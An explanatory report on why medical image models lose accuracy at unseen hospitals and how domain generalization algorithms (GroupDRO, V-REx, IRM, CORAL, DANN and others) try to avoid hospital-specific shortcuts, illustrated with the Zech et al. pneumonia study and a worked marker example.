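# Domain generalization algorithms versus ordinary training on held-out hospitals

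## Why test a medical model on a hospital it has never seen?

A medical prediction model takes patient data, such as a chest radiograph or an intensive-care record, and returns a probability that the patient has some condition. These models learn from the records of one or a few hospitals, but their developers usually hope to use them in many more. Hospitals differ in their scanners, imaging protocols, patients and diagnostic habits, and models often lose accuracy when they move from one to another. Domain generalization is the field of machine learning concerned with preventing this loss. Its algorithms use labelled data from several sources, here the training hospitals, and are designed to produce a single model that also works at a source that contributed no data. Ordinary training pools the data and fits one model to it, ignoring which hospital each record came from.

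Researchers compare domain generalization algorithms with ordinary training by keeping a whole hospital out of training and testing on it afterwards. If they instead tested on a random tenth of the patients from every hospital, a model could score well by recognizing the hospital. The random split would be far easier, though, and holding out a whole hospital removes a good deal of training data.

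### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three American sources: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from the Indiana University network. In the Mount Sinai data, 34.2% of films were labelled positive for pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Zech and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the patients, since most Mount Sinai films came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly to labelling, since they counted a Mount Sinai film as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

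They trained the same image network on NIH films, on Mount Sinai films and on both together, and kept every Indiana film for testing. They measured performance by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen film with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen film without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

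| Training data | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

A developer who had data from two hospitals and split the patients at random would have published the score of 0.931. Yet within each hospital, the same model scored only 0.805 and 0.733, about the same as the single-hospital models scored on patients from their own hospitals. Adding a second hospital's data had barely improved the model's ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones in the same hospital.

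The gain came from the way pooled AUROC compares pairs of films, one with pneumonia and one without. If the test films had the same pneumonia rates as the full datasets, the film with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the other from NIH in roughly 73% of pairs. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by scoring every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film. Zech and colleagues tested this rule by ranking films only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, and it scored 0.861.

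The model ranked Indiana's patients about as well as it ranked those at either training hospital, even though its score fell from 0.931 to 0.815. The higher score included credit for ranking patients from one hospital against patients from the other, which a test at Indiana alone cannot give. The Indiana score is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.745 to 0.885, because only 39 of the films there showed pneumonia.

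Zech and colleagues trained a separate network only to identify which hospital system a film came from, and it was correct for 99.95% of NIH test films, 99.98% of Mount Sinai films and 95.59% of Indiana films. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right, which looks different from site to site. The network did not need the token, though. When the researchers divided each image into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% certainty. A network could also separate Mount Sinai's inpatient films from its emergency department films without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand.

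Later work has not found an easy way to remove these traces. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks to identify which of four public datasets a chest X-ray came from, a task on which guessing scores 25%. Their best network still scored 99.28% after they cropped the images to the lungs and covered the top corners with black patches. It scored 98.96% when they removed everything except the lungs, heart and adjoining vessels.

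A network's ability to identify the hospital does not prove that a pneumonia model uses that information. Zech and colleagues tested this more directly by varying prevalence. They drew training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from NIH and half from Mount Sinai, with 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from the two training hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When Mount Sinai had 9.9% pneumonia and NIH 0.1%, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. Reversing the imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. The rise at the training hospitals is large and well measured. The drop at Indiana is in the direction one would expect if the model relied on hospital identity, but its size deserves little weight because Indiana had only 39 positive cases and the intervals for the balanced and unbalanced models overlap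 there.

AUROC also measures only how well a model ranks films and does not indicate where to set the threshold between positive and negative. The pooled model had an AUROC of 0.815, but at a threshold that caught 38 of Indiana's 39 pneumonia cases, it also flagged 77% of the films without pneumonia. A model with that AUROC can therefore raise too many false alarms to be useful in a clinic.

### Shortcuts, and why some of them travel

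A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. The look of a Mount Sinai film is one example. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives two more, the patient's position and text printed on the image. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts more narrowly, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions.

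A shortcut that need not hold at a new hospital may still hold there. In pneumothorax, for example, air collects around the lung, and the lung may collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, so drains are common on films with a positive label, and *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes the drain as a typical shortcut for this diagnosis. Because hospitals everywhere use drains, a model that detects them could keep a good AUROC at a new hospital but, as Zech and colleagues warn, miss an untreated pneumothorax in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department.

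Early COVID-19 detection models showed both kinds of shortcut. Many took their positive films from one source and their negative films from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model and found that it lost half of its predictive performance on films from new hospitals. They did not attribute the remaining half to pathology, because networks could still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam through the body on the outside films, and could use either to predict the disease if it also correlated with COVID-19 there.

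### Ordinary training and its rival

The formal name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. It chooses the model *f* with the lowest average loss over the pooled training data:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *x* is a film or record, *y* is its label, ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse, and *n* is the total number of cases from all the training hospitals. Each case counts once, so a hospital with 100,000 films outweighs one with 4,000. The formula does not include which hospital a case came from. If using a metal token in the corner of a film lowers the average penalty, training encourages the model to use it, just as it encourages the model to use a shadow in the lung.

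*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) argues that pooling data from different sources discards the information needed to distinguish correlations that hold across sources from those that vary. Its example is a classifier trained on photographs that mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. Suppose 80% of the cows stand on grass in photographs from one country and 90% in photographs from another. Comparing the two collections shows that the link between cows and grass varies, while the link between cows and their shape does not. If the photographs are pooled, that difference is lost, and the data show only that grass is a good predictor.

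Domain generalization keeps the collections separate. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) define it in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* as using several labelled datasets, each from a different domain, to learn a predictor that performs well on an unseen domain. They point out that an algorithm has no data from the unseen domain, so it has to assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the new one. The algorithms differ mainly in what they assume stays the same.

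Arjovsky and colleagues state the goal as a worst case. Write *R<sup>e</sup>(f)* for the expected loss of model *f* at hospital *e*. The aim is to make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f)=\max_{e\,\in\,\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^{e}(f)$$

OOD stands for "out of distribution", and the set under the maximum contains every possible environment, including hypothetical ones. Arjovsky and colleagues even mention environments in which someone has switched off the Sun. For medicine, one might limit the set to every hospital where the model could plausibly be used, with next year's scanners as well as today's.

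No study can measure a model's worst-case loss over all hospitals. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) acknowledge in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* that researchers use the loss on an unseen test environment instead. The loss at one held-out hospital is a lower bound on the worst case, so a bad result refutes a claim of robustness, but a good one doesn't show how the model would do at the next hospital. Holding out each of four datasets in turn gives four such results, which are not independent because any two of the models share most of their training data.

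Some of the medical literature sets a less demanding goal. *Domain Generalization for Medical Image Analysis* (Yoon, Oh and colleagues, 2023) defines it as minimizing the expected error on the unseen target data, rather than the largest error across all conceivable sites. This is closer to what a test on a held-out hospital measures, though the chosen hospital may not represent the others well.

### What the test hospital contributes before the test

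Papers use "generalization" for three set-ups that give the model very different amounts of help.

A random split tests a model on new patients from the same hospitals it was trained on. Zech and colleagues' 0.931 comes from such a split, in which no NIH or Mount Sinai patient appeared in both the training and test data. Splitting by patient prevents the model from memorizing individuals, but not from learning features specific to their hospitals. Studies designed to test generalization can have the same flaw. Zhang and colleagues criticize an earlier pneumonia experiment on data from two hospitals because its training and test domains overlapped substantially.

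Data from a held-out hospital is used only for testing. Only this set-up is domain generalization, and its scores can be low and vary widely. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on one chest dataset at a time and tested each on three others. One design trained on PadChest, a Spanish dataset, had an AUROC of 0.944 on new patients from PadChest and 0.646 on CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. Designs trained on CheXpert scored from 0.543 to 0.880 on PadChest. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed throughout, so some of that spread may be luck. A difference of a few hundredths between two methods, from one run at one hospital, would be weak evidence for either.

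Adaptation lets a model use some data from the new hospital, which domain generalization does not allow. In transfer learning, developers fine-tune an existing model on labelled cases from the new site. Unsupervised domain adaptation needs only unlabelled cases, and test-time adaptation adjusts the model on a small batch, or even a single case, as it arrives. Adaptation is often more practical, since a hospital about to install a model may well have thousands of unlabelled films. But because an adapted model has this extra information, a good score for one approach is not evidence about the other.

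### Two claims that often arrive together

*An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) shows how a result at a new hospital can lead to a claim about what a model relies on. Its method trains a pneumonia classifier to be invariant to whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, a detail that can reveal how ill the patient was. The paper reports better predictions than a standard baseline on external hospital data, and it presents the approach as a way to learn models "that do not depend on confounders".

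Testing at a held-out hospital can show whether a domain generalization algorithm predicts better than ordinary training. It is doubtful that any improvement would hold across hospitals and algorithms, since Zhang and colleagues found no consistent advantage over ordinary training on chest radiographs. A high AUROC also doesn't establish that a model is independent of confounders, because the model could be relying on a shortcut such as a chest drain. If an algorithm does beat ordinary training at the held-out hospital, the model may have stopped using a shortcut, or it may have found one that works there too.

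## How do the algorithms try to ignore the hospital?

A domain generalization algorithm gets the same information as ordinary training, plus the hospital that each training case came from. The training data don't label which features are shortcuts. Most of the algorithms use the hospital labels to calculate an invariance penalty, which is added to the training loss. Depending on the algorithm, the penalty grows when the size of the errors, the best classifier or the distribution of the features differs between the training hospitals.

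Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write a model as two parts, *f* = *w* ∘ *φ*. The featurizer *φ* turns a film into a list of numbers, called features, and the classifier *w* turns those numbers into a prediction. In a neural network, *w* is usually the last layer and *φ* is everything before it.

### A film marker at three hospitals

Suppose half of the patients at every hospital have a disease. At every hospital, a true sign of the disease, such as a shadow in the lung, is present in 75% of the sick and absent in 75% of the healthy, so it agrees with the label for 75% of patients. A marker printed on the film agrees with the label for 90% of patients at hospital A, 80% at B and 10% at C. Hospitals A and B supply equal numbers of training films, and C is the held-out hospital. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the sign and the marker are independent.

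| Rule | Error at A | Error at B | Average of A and B | Error at held-out C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the sign | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Follow the marker | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

The percentages come from Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues made from images of handwritten digits. The digit's shape corresponds to the sign, and its colour to the marker. The hospital version and all the arithmetic on it below are original to this report.

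Ordinary training selects the marker because its average error is 0.15, compared with 0.25 for the sign, and the resulting model is wrong about 90% of the patients at C. A real network could use both features, but the best combined model would follow the marker whenever the two disagreed, because the marker is right more often on the pooled training films. Its yes-or-no decisions would match those of the marker rule, so comparing only the two rules leaves out little.

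### Evening out the errors

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, changes ordinary training the least. It replaces the average loss with the loss at the worst training hospital:

$$\min_f\ \max_{e\,\in\,\text{training hospitals}} R^{e}(f)$$

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a practical way to train large networks on this objective. Every hospital starts with the same weight. At each step, the algorithm draws a film, calculates the model's loss on it, and multiplies the weight of that film's hospital by a number that grows exponentially with the loss. It rescales the weights to add up to 1, then updates the model, taking a larger step if the film's hospital has a larger weight. Over time, the weight moves to the hospital where the model does worst.

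In the marker example, the weight moves to B, but this doesn't help because the marker has a lower error than the sign even there (0.20 against 0.25). The marker's weighted error stays between 0.10 and 0.20 no matter how the algorithm divides the weight between A and B. GroupDRO would drop the marker only if the marker agreed with the label less than 75% of the time at some training hospital. If a third training hospital had 70% agreement, the marker's worst error would be 0.30, and GroupDRO would switch to the sign. Ordinary training would still keep the marker, because the marker's average error over the three hospitals would be only 0.20.

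GroupDRO assumes that the new hospital is a mixture of the training hospitals. Hospital C breaks this assumption because no mixture of 90% and 80% agreement gives 10%.

Sagawa and colleagues grouped their data by label and by a shortcut they already knew about, rather than by hospital or other data source. In one experiment, they pasted waterbirds and landbirds onto photographs of water and land, mostly matching the bird to its habitat, which left only 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 training images. After tuning both methods, they reported that accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 91.4% with GroupDRO and 63.7% with ordinary training.

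The same grouping would solve the marker example. One group would contain the sick patients whose films lack the marker. The marker rule gets all of them wrong and the sign rule gets a quarter wrong, so the worst-group errors would be 1.00 and 0.25. But someone would have to know about the marker and record it for every film. Grouping by hospital avoids this requirement, but GroupDRO then loses most of its effectiveness against this shortcut.

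Sagawa and colleagues found a further problem with very large networks. A network that fits every training film perfectly has zero training loss at every hospital, so GroupDRO has no worst hospital to give more weight. On a dataset of celebrity faces, GroupDRO and ordinary training both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group when trained to convergence with standard settings. GroupDRO did better when the researchers stopped training early or penalized large network weights much more strongly than usual. Any penalty on differences in training loss has the same weakness, because there are no differences to penalize when every loss is zero.

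V-REx, short for variance risk extrapolation, penalizes unequal losses directly. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the hospitals' losses to the usual objective. For *m* training hospitals, and with the losses averaged, it is:

$$\min_f\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{e=1}^{m}R^{e}(f)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^{1}(f),\dots,R^{m}(f)\big)$$

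Setting the penalty weight *β* to zero gives ordinary training in which each hospital counts equally. As *β* grows, training puts more emphasis on making the losses equal across hospitals and less on lowering them, and it may raise the loss at the hospital where the model does best.

If the loss in the marker example is the error rate, the sign has the same loss at A and B, so its variance is zero and its total is 0.25 for any *β*. The marker's errors of 0.10 and 0.20 are each 0.05 from their mean, which gives a variance of 0.0025 and a total of 0.15 + 0.0025*β*. The sign has the lower total only when *β* exceeds 40. Krueger and colleagues add the losses instead of averaging them, which raises the threshold to 80. Risk variance penalization (RVP), a similar method that Zhang and colleagues also tested on medical data, uses the standard deviation instead of the variance, which lowers the threshold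 to 2. The right weight therefore depends on the formula, the loss and how much the shortcut varies, and a developer doesn't know how much a hidden shortcut varies.

Krueger and colleagues assume that the differences among the training hospitals show what kind of change to expect at a new hospital, but not how large it will be. GroupDRO uses only weights of zero or more to average the training losses, while the minimax version of their method also allows negative weights. A weight of 1.5 on B and −0.5 on A gives the marker an error of 1.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.25. This is its error at an imaginary hospital half a step beyond B, where the marker agrees with the label 75% of the time and is no better than the sign. With any more extrapolation, the method drops the marker. Hospital C, where the marker agrees with the label 10% of the time, is much further in the same direction.

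The method goes wrong when a real sign of disease is less reliable at one hospital than at another. Suppose the sign were right for 85% of patients at A and 75% at B, because B takes more films at the bedside and those are harder to read. The sign's losses would vary as much as the marker's do, and V-REx would penalize the two features equally. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a poor fit from noise in the data, so it can make predictions equally bad everywhere. They also prove that equalizing losses recovers the causal mechanism behind the outcome if the inputs include the outcome's causes, the domains differ only through interventions on the inputs, and the prediction problem is equally noisy for all inputs. A radiograph shows the effects of pneumonia, not its causes, so the first condition holds only if one treats the label as a radiologist's reading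 of the film.

### Requiring the same best classifier

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) grew out of a method called invariant causal prediction, which looks for a set of variables that predicts the outcome with the same pattern of errors in every environment. That search needs a list of meaningful variables, and its cost grows exponentially with the length of the list, which rules it out for images made of pixels. (Anchor regression, a method for linear models, has the same ancestor.) Arjovsky and colleagues instead train a network to construct the features. They require that a single classifier on top of the features be the best possible one at every training hospital:

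$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e}R^{e}(w\circ\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w}R^{e}(\bar w\circ\phi)\ \text{ for every training hospital } e$$

This problem has two levels. The outer level searches for features. For each candidate set of features, the inner level finds the best classifier at each hospital separately, and the candidate passes only if a single classifier is best at every hospital.

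If the features contain only the marker, the best classifier at A gives a patient with the marker a 90% probability of disease, while the best classifier at B gives 80%. No single classifier is best at both, so the marker fails. If the features contain only the sign, the best classifier at both hospitals gives a patient with the sign 75%, so the sign passes. The test works only with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities, such as the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use. If the loss counted only wrong yes-or-no answers, "follow the marker" would be the best rule at both hospitals, and the marker would pass.

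Solving the inner problem again at every step of training would be very slow. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty, in a version they call IRMv1:

$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{e}R^{e}(\phi)+\lambda\,\Big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1.0}\,R^{e}(w\cdot\phi)\Big\|^{2}$$

Here *φ* produces the final score, and *w* is a dummy number that multiplies every score and always equals 1. The gradient measures how fast the loss at hospital *e* would change if *w* moved slightly away from 1. If the gradient is zero at every hospital, scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not reduce the loss at any of them.

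A model that follows the marker and fits the pooled data predicts with 85% confidence. That is too low for A, where the marker is right 90% of the time, and too high for B, where it is right 80% of the time. Scaling the scores up would lower the loss at A, and scaling them down would lower it at B, so neither gradient is zero. With the cross-entropy loss, each squared gradient is about 0.0075. A model that follows the sign with 75% confidence has a gradient of exactly zero at both hospitals, and its total is lower once *λ* exceeds roughly 20. In this example, then, IRMv1 in effect checks the model's calibration at each hospital.

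Arjovsky and colleagues first considered a more obvious penalty, the distance between the shared classifier and each hospital's own best classifier. In a small linear example, that distance jumped abruptly where the model stopped using the unstable feature and shrank towards zero as the model relied on it more, so training by small steps would have gone in the wrong direction. The gradient penalty changes smoothly and is zero at the right solution.

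The gradient penalty is weaker than the original requirement, however. A single multiplier can detect a model that is too confident overall at one hospital, but it can miss one that is too confident about some films and too cautious about others, since the two effects may cancel. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty based on linear classifiers may be zero for a model that is not invariant, and they left open whether the rest of the objective always rules out such models.

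Arjovsky and colleagues also require the training hospitals to differ enough. Two random halves of one hospital's data are useless because they follow the same distribution, and splitting on an arbitrary variable can create a new false correlation. For linear models, they prove that the invariance found in training extends to all environments if there are more than *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* training environments and they are not too alike. Here *d* is the number of input variables and *r* is the number of independent directions that the features keep. With 100 variables and 10 directions, the guarantee requires more than 100 hospitals, far more than a typical medical study has. Arjovsky and colleagues call this result pessimistic, and two environments were enough in their digit experiment. They could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear networks, and later papers proved that the method can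 fail in such cases.

The digit experiment agrees with the arithmetic above. These are the accuracies that Krueger and colleagues report for Colored MNIST, including the earlier results of Arjovsky and colleagues:

| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| GroupDRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
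| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

Models trained with ordinary training or GroupDRO relied mostly on colour, and the two penalties mostly removed that reliance. The table is weak evidence that anyone could repeat this at a new hospital, because Krueger and colleagues say some of the scores came from tuning on the test set. They also compared the methods on a version of Colored MNIST that holds out each environment in turn, choosing the settings with only data from the training environments. Average accuracy was 52.0% for ordinary training, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx. A penalty that can remove a shortcut at the right weight is of little use if researchers can't find that weight from the training data.

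### Making the features look alike

Another family of algorithms compares hospitals by their features rather than by the size of their errors. If the features have the same distribution at every hospital, they give no information about where a film came from. Most of these algorithms were first developed for domain adaptation, where they match the training data to unlabelled data from the new hospital. In domain generalization, they match the training hospitals to one another, on the assumption that the features will also look the same at the next hospital.

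CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares covariances, which describe how much each feature varies and how strongly pairs of features rise and fall together. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, define the loss for two data sources as:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{CORAL}}=\frac{1}{4d^{2}}\,\big\|C_A-C_B\big\|_F^{2}$$

*C<sub>A</sub>* and *C<sub>B</sub>* are the covariance matrices of the features at the two hospitals, and *d* is the number of features. The double bars with the subscript *F* mean to subtract the matrices entry by entry, square the differences and add them up. The algorithm multiplies this loss by a weight and adds it to the usual classification loss. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's version for domain generalization also matches the average of each feature.

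The network still needs the classification loss. Sun and Saenko point out that without it, the network could map every image to the same point, which would match the covariances perfectly but leave no information in the features. They weighted the CORAL loss so that the two losses were about equal at the end of training. In one of their experiments on photographs of office objects, the two sources' covariances were at least 100 times further apart without the CORAL loss than with it.

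Two distributions can have the same averages and covariances and still differ in shape, a limitation that *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) acknowledges. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, can detect such differences. It uses a kernel *k*, a function that measures how similar two feature lists are, and compares similarity within hospitals with similarity between them:

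$$\mathrm{MMD}^{2}=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(b,b')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b)$$

In this formula, *a* and *a′* are the features of two random films from A, and *b* and *b′* are those of two random films from B. The result is zero if films from the same hospital are no more alike than films from different hospitals. With a suitable kernel, such as the bell-shaped Gaussian, it is zero only when the features from A and B have identical distributions. Sun and Saenko note that CORAL is similar to MMD with a polynomial kernel.

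Domain-adversarial neural networks (DANN) use a second classifier in place of a formula for distance. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, train three parts together: the featurizer *φ*, the disease classifier *w*, and a domain classifier, here called *h*, which tries to identify the hospital from the features. In a simplified form, with *L* for the loss of the hospital classifier, the objective is:

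$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \max_{h}\ \sum_{e}R^{e}(w\circ\phi)-\lambda\,L(h\circ\phi)$$

At each training step, the film passes through the featurizer, and both classifiers make a prediction from the same features. Training adjusts each classifier's weights to reduce that classifier's loss, and adjusts the featurizer's weights to reduce the disease loss but *increase* the hospital loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) describes how to do this with ordinary software by placing a gradient reversal layer between the featurizer and the hospital classifier. The layer leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −*λ* on the way back, so the featurizer's update makes the hospital harder to identify instead of easier. After training, the developer discards the hospital classifier.

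Ganin and colleagues justify the design with a theorem from the theory of domain adaptation. Apart from terms for the size of the samples, it is:

$$\text{error at new site}\ \le\ \text{error at training site}+\text{distance between the sites}+c$$

One common estimate of the distance between two sites is 2(1 − 2*ε*), where *ε* is the error rate of a classifier that tries to tell them apart. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 2 if it makes no errors. Zech and colleagues' network could tell NIH films from Mount Sinai films almost perfectly, so the distance between the raw films is almost 2, and DANN has a lot of site information to remove.

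Two things weaken the guarantee for domain generalization. First, the theorem concerns the distance to the new site, but a developer without films from that site can reduce only the distances among the training hospitals. Second, the last term, *c*, depends on the features. It is the combined error of the best single classifier for both sites, and it rises if the featurizer discards a real sign of disease to hide the hospital. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that researchers often treat *c* as a constant.

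CORAL, MMD and DANN all fail on the marker example because the marker is equally common at hospitals A and B. It appears on 90% of sick patients' films and 10% of healthy patients' films at A, and on 80% and 20% at B, which is half of all films at each hospital. A network whose only feature is the marker therefore has the same feature distribution at both. The averages and covariances match, the MMD is zero, and a hospital classifier does no better than chance. The penalty is zero, and the classification loss favours the marker. Hospital C also has the marker on half of its films, so even access to unlabelled films from C would not reveal the problem.

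This changes slightly if the network keeps both features. With present coded as 1 and absent as −1, the covariance between sign and marker is 0.4 at A and 0.3 at B, which gives a CORAL loss of 0.00125. A classifier that guesses the hospital from whether sign and marker agree would be right 52.5% of the time. The penalty applies to the combination of the two features, not to the marker itself. The network can remove the penalty by discarding either feature, and discarding the sign leaves it with the lower training error.

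Plain matching also assumes that the disease is about equally common everywhere. If the features have the same distribution at two hospitals, the model must call the same share of patients positive at both. Prevalence differed by 33 percentage points between Mount Sinai and NIH, so such a model's error rates at the two hospitals must add up to at least 33 points, however clearly the films show the disease. Krueger and colleagues make the same objection to adversarial matching when prevalence changes.

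### Matching the sick with the sick

The class-conditional version of DANN, called CDANN or C-DANN, removes this last assumption. It compares sick patients at A with sick patients at B, and healthy patients with healthy patients. *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021) describes the mechanism as class-specific identification of the domain. In effect there is one hospital classifier for each label *y*:

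$$\min_{\phi,\,w}\ \max_{h_0,\,h_1}\ \sum_{e}R^{e}(w\circ\phi)-\lambda\sum_{y\in\{0,1\}}L_y(h_y\circ\phi)$$

*L<sub>y</sub>* is the loss in identifying the hospital among patients with label *y*. The marker now helps identify the hospital, because it appears on 90% of sick patients' films at A and 80% at B. A hospital classifier that guesses A when a sick patient's film has the marker, and B when it doesn't, is right 55% of the time. The sign doesn't help, because it appears in 75% of sick patients at both hospitals. With a large enough *λ*, the network stops using the marker and keeps using the sign. Arjovsky and colleagues agree that class-conditional matching could in principle solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does.

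Class-conditional matching assumes that a disease looks the same at every hospital, which is often false. Suppose that the shadow is visible in 60% of mild cases and 90% of severe ones, and that half of the sick patients at hospital A have severe disease, while all of those at hospital B do. The shadow then appears in 75% of sick patients at A and 90% at B. This gap is wider than the marker's, so class-conditional matching would penalize the shadow, a real sign of disease, more heavily than the marker, which is only a shortcut.

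Class-conditional matching and IRM make assumptions that conflict when prevalence differs between hospitals. Class-conditional matching assumes that the features are equally common among the sick everywhere, and IRM assumes that a given feature implies the same probability of disease everywhere. Suppose a sign is present in 75% of the sick and absent in 75% of the healthy. A patient with the sign has a 61% chance of having the disease at Mount Sinai's prevalence of 34.2%, but only a 3.5% chance at NIH's prevalence of 1.2%. IRM would therefore penalize this sign, and class-conditional matching would not. Krueger and colleagues consider the class-conditional assumption more sensible when the label causes the input, as a disease causes a shadow. On that view, a large difference in prevalence is a reason to expect problems with IRM on medical images. A developer could resample the cases before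 training to equalize prevalence, which removes the conflict in this example.

### Comparing gradients and rehearsing the test

A gradient is the list of changes to the model's weights that would most quickly raise the loss, so training moves the weights the opposite way. IGA, or inter-environmental gradient alignment, penalizes differences between the average gradients of the training hospitals. Zhang and colleagues say it aims to learn features that, once known, make the label independent of the hospital, which is close to what IRM requires. A model that follows the marker with 85% confidence has average gradients that point in opposite directions at A and B, so IGA penalizes it. A model that follows the sign has an average gradient of zero at both hospitals, so IGA does not penalize it.

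Fishr compares the variance of the gradients across individual cases between hospitals, instead of their average. In the two-rule example, the variance depends only on how often the rule is right. For the marker it is 0.09 at A and 0.16 at B, while for the sign it is 0.1875 at both, so Fishr also penalizes the marker. Like V-REx, it would penalize a real sign that was more reliable at one hospital than at the other.

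MLDG (meta-learning for domain generalization) simulates the held-out test during training instead of adding an explicit penalty. At each step, it sets aside one or more training hospitals, computes a trial update on the others, and measures the updated model's loss on the hospitals set aside. It then adjusts the original weights to lower both this loss and the loss on the other hospitals. This assumes that moving between training hospitals is like moving to a new one. The method would still favor the marker, because a model that learned the marker at A would make fewer errors at B than a model that learned the sign.

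Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tested Inter-domain Mixup, which blends pairs of images from different domains, along with their labels, and runs ordinary training on the blends. Blending can blur the differences in appearance between two hospitals, but it doesn't stop the model from relying on a marker that predicts the label at both.

### A shortcut that never varies

If the example is changed so that the marker agrees with the label for 90% of patients at B as well as at A, its error is 0.10 at both hospitals. The variance of the losses is then zero, a patient with the marker has a 90% chance of disease at either hospital, and the marker is equally common among the sick at both. Every penalty above is therefore zero for the marker, however heavily it is weighted. GroupDRO prefers the marker because its worst error is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for the alternative, and under MLDG the marker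 transfers perfectly between A and B. All of these methods select the marker, as ordinary training does, and misclassify 90% of the patients at C.

A shortcut whose reliability varies only a little between hospitals is nearly as hard to remove. If the marker agreed with the label for 86% of patients at A and 84% at B, its average error would still be 0.15, but V-REx would need a penalty weight above 1,000 instead of 40. A weight that high would also penalize any real sign whose reliability differed slightly between hospitals. Networks also learn from small batches of films, which makes small differences hard to detect. With 32 films from each hospital, the difference between the marker's two error rates typically varies by about 0.09 from batch to batch by chance. That is much larger than a true difference of 0.02 and nearly as large as the difference of 0.10 in the original example.

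More training hospitals help only if the shortcut behaves differently in at least one of them. A few more hospitals might be enough for a side marker whose design varies between sites. But if chest drains predict a collapsed lung equally well at every training hospital, none of these algorithms can learn from the hospital labels that a drain is a treatment rather than a sign of the disease.

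## What makes a comparison with ordinary training fair?

Most domain generalization algorithms have a setting that ordinary training lacks, such as a penalty weight, and researchers have to choose its value. Before 2020, they chose it in different ways, and some papers did not explain how. Papers also used different networks and datasets, so an algorithm could appear to beat ordinary training only because its developers had used a larger network or tuned it more carefully. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a shared collection of datasets and code, to compare the algorithms under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues later modified its code for their benchmark on hospital data.

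### How DomainBed works

DomainBed contains seven image datasets, the smallest with 9,991 images and the largest with 586,575. Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST vary the colour and angle of digits. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with paintings, sketches or clip art, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. The domains of Terra Incognita are four places where camera traps photographed wild animals, so it is probably the closest of the seven to a set of hospitals.

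In the first version of their paper, from 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms, including ordinary training, and trained 45,900 models. The version published in 2021 covers fourteen algorithms and 58,000 models.

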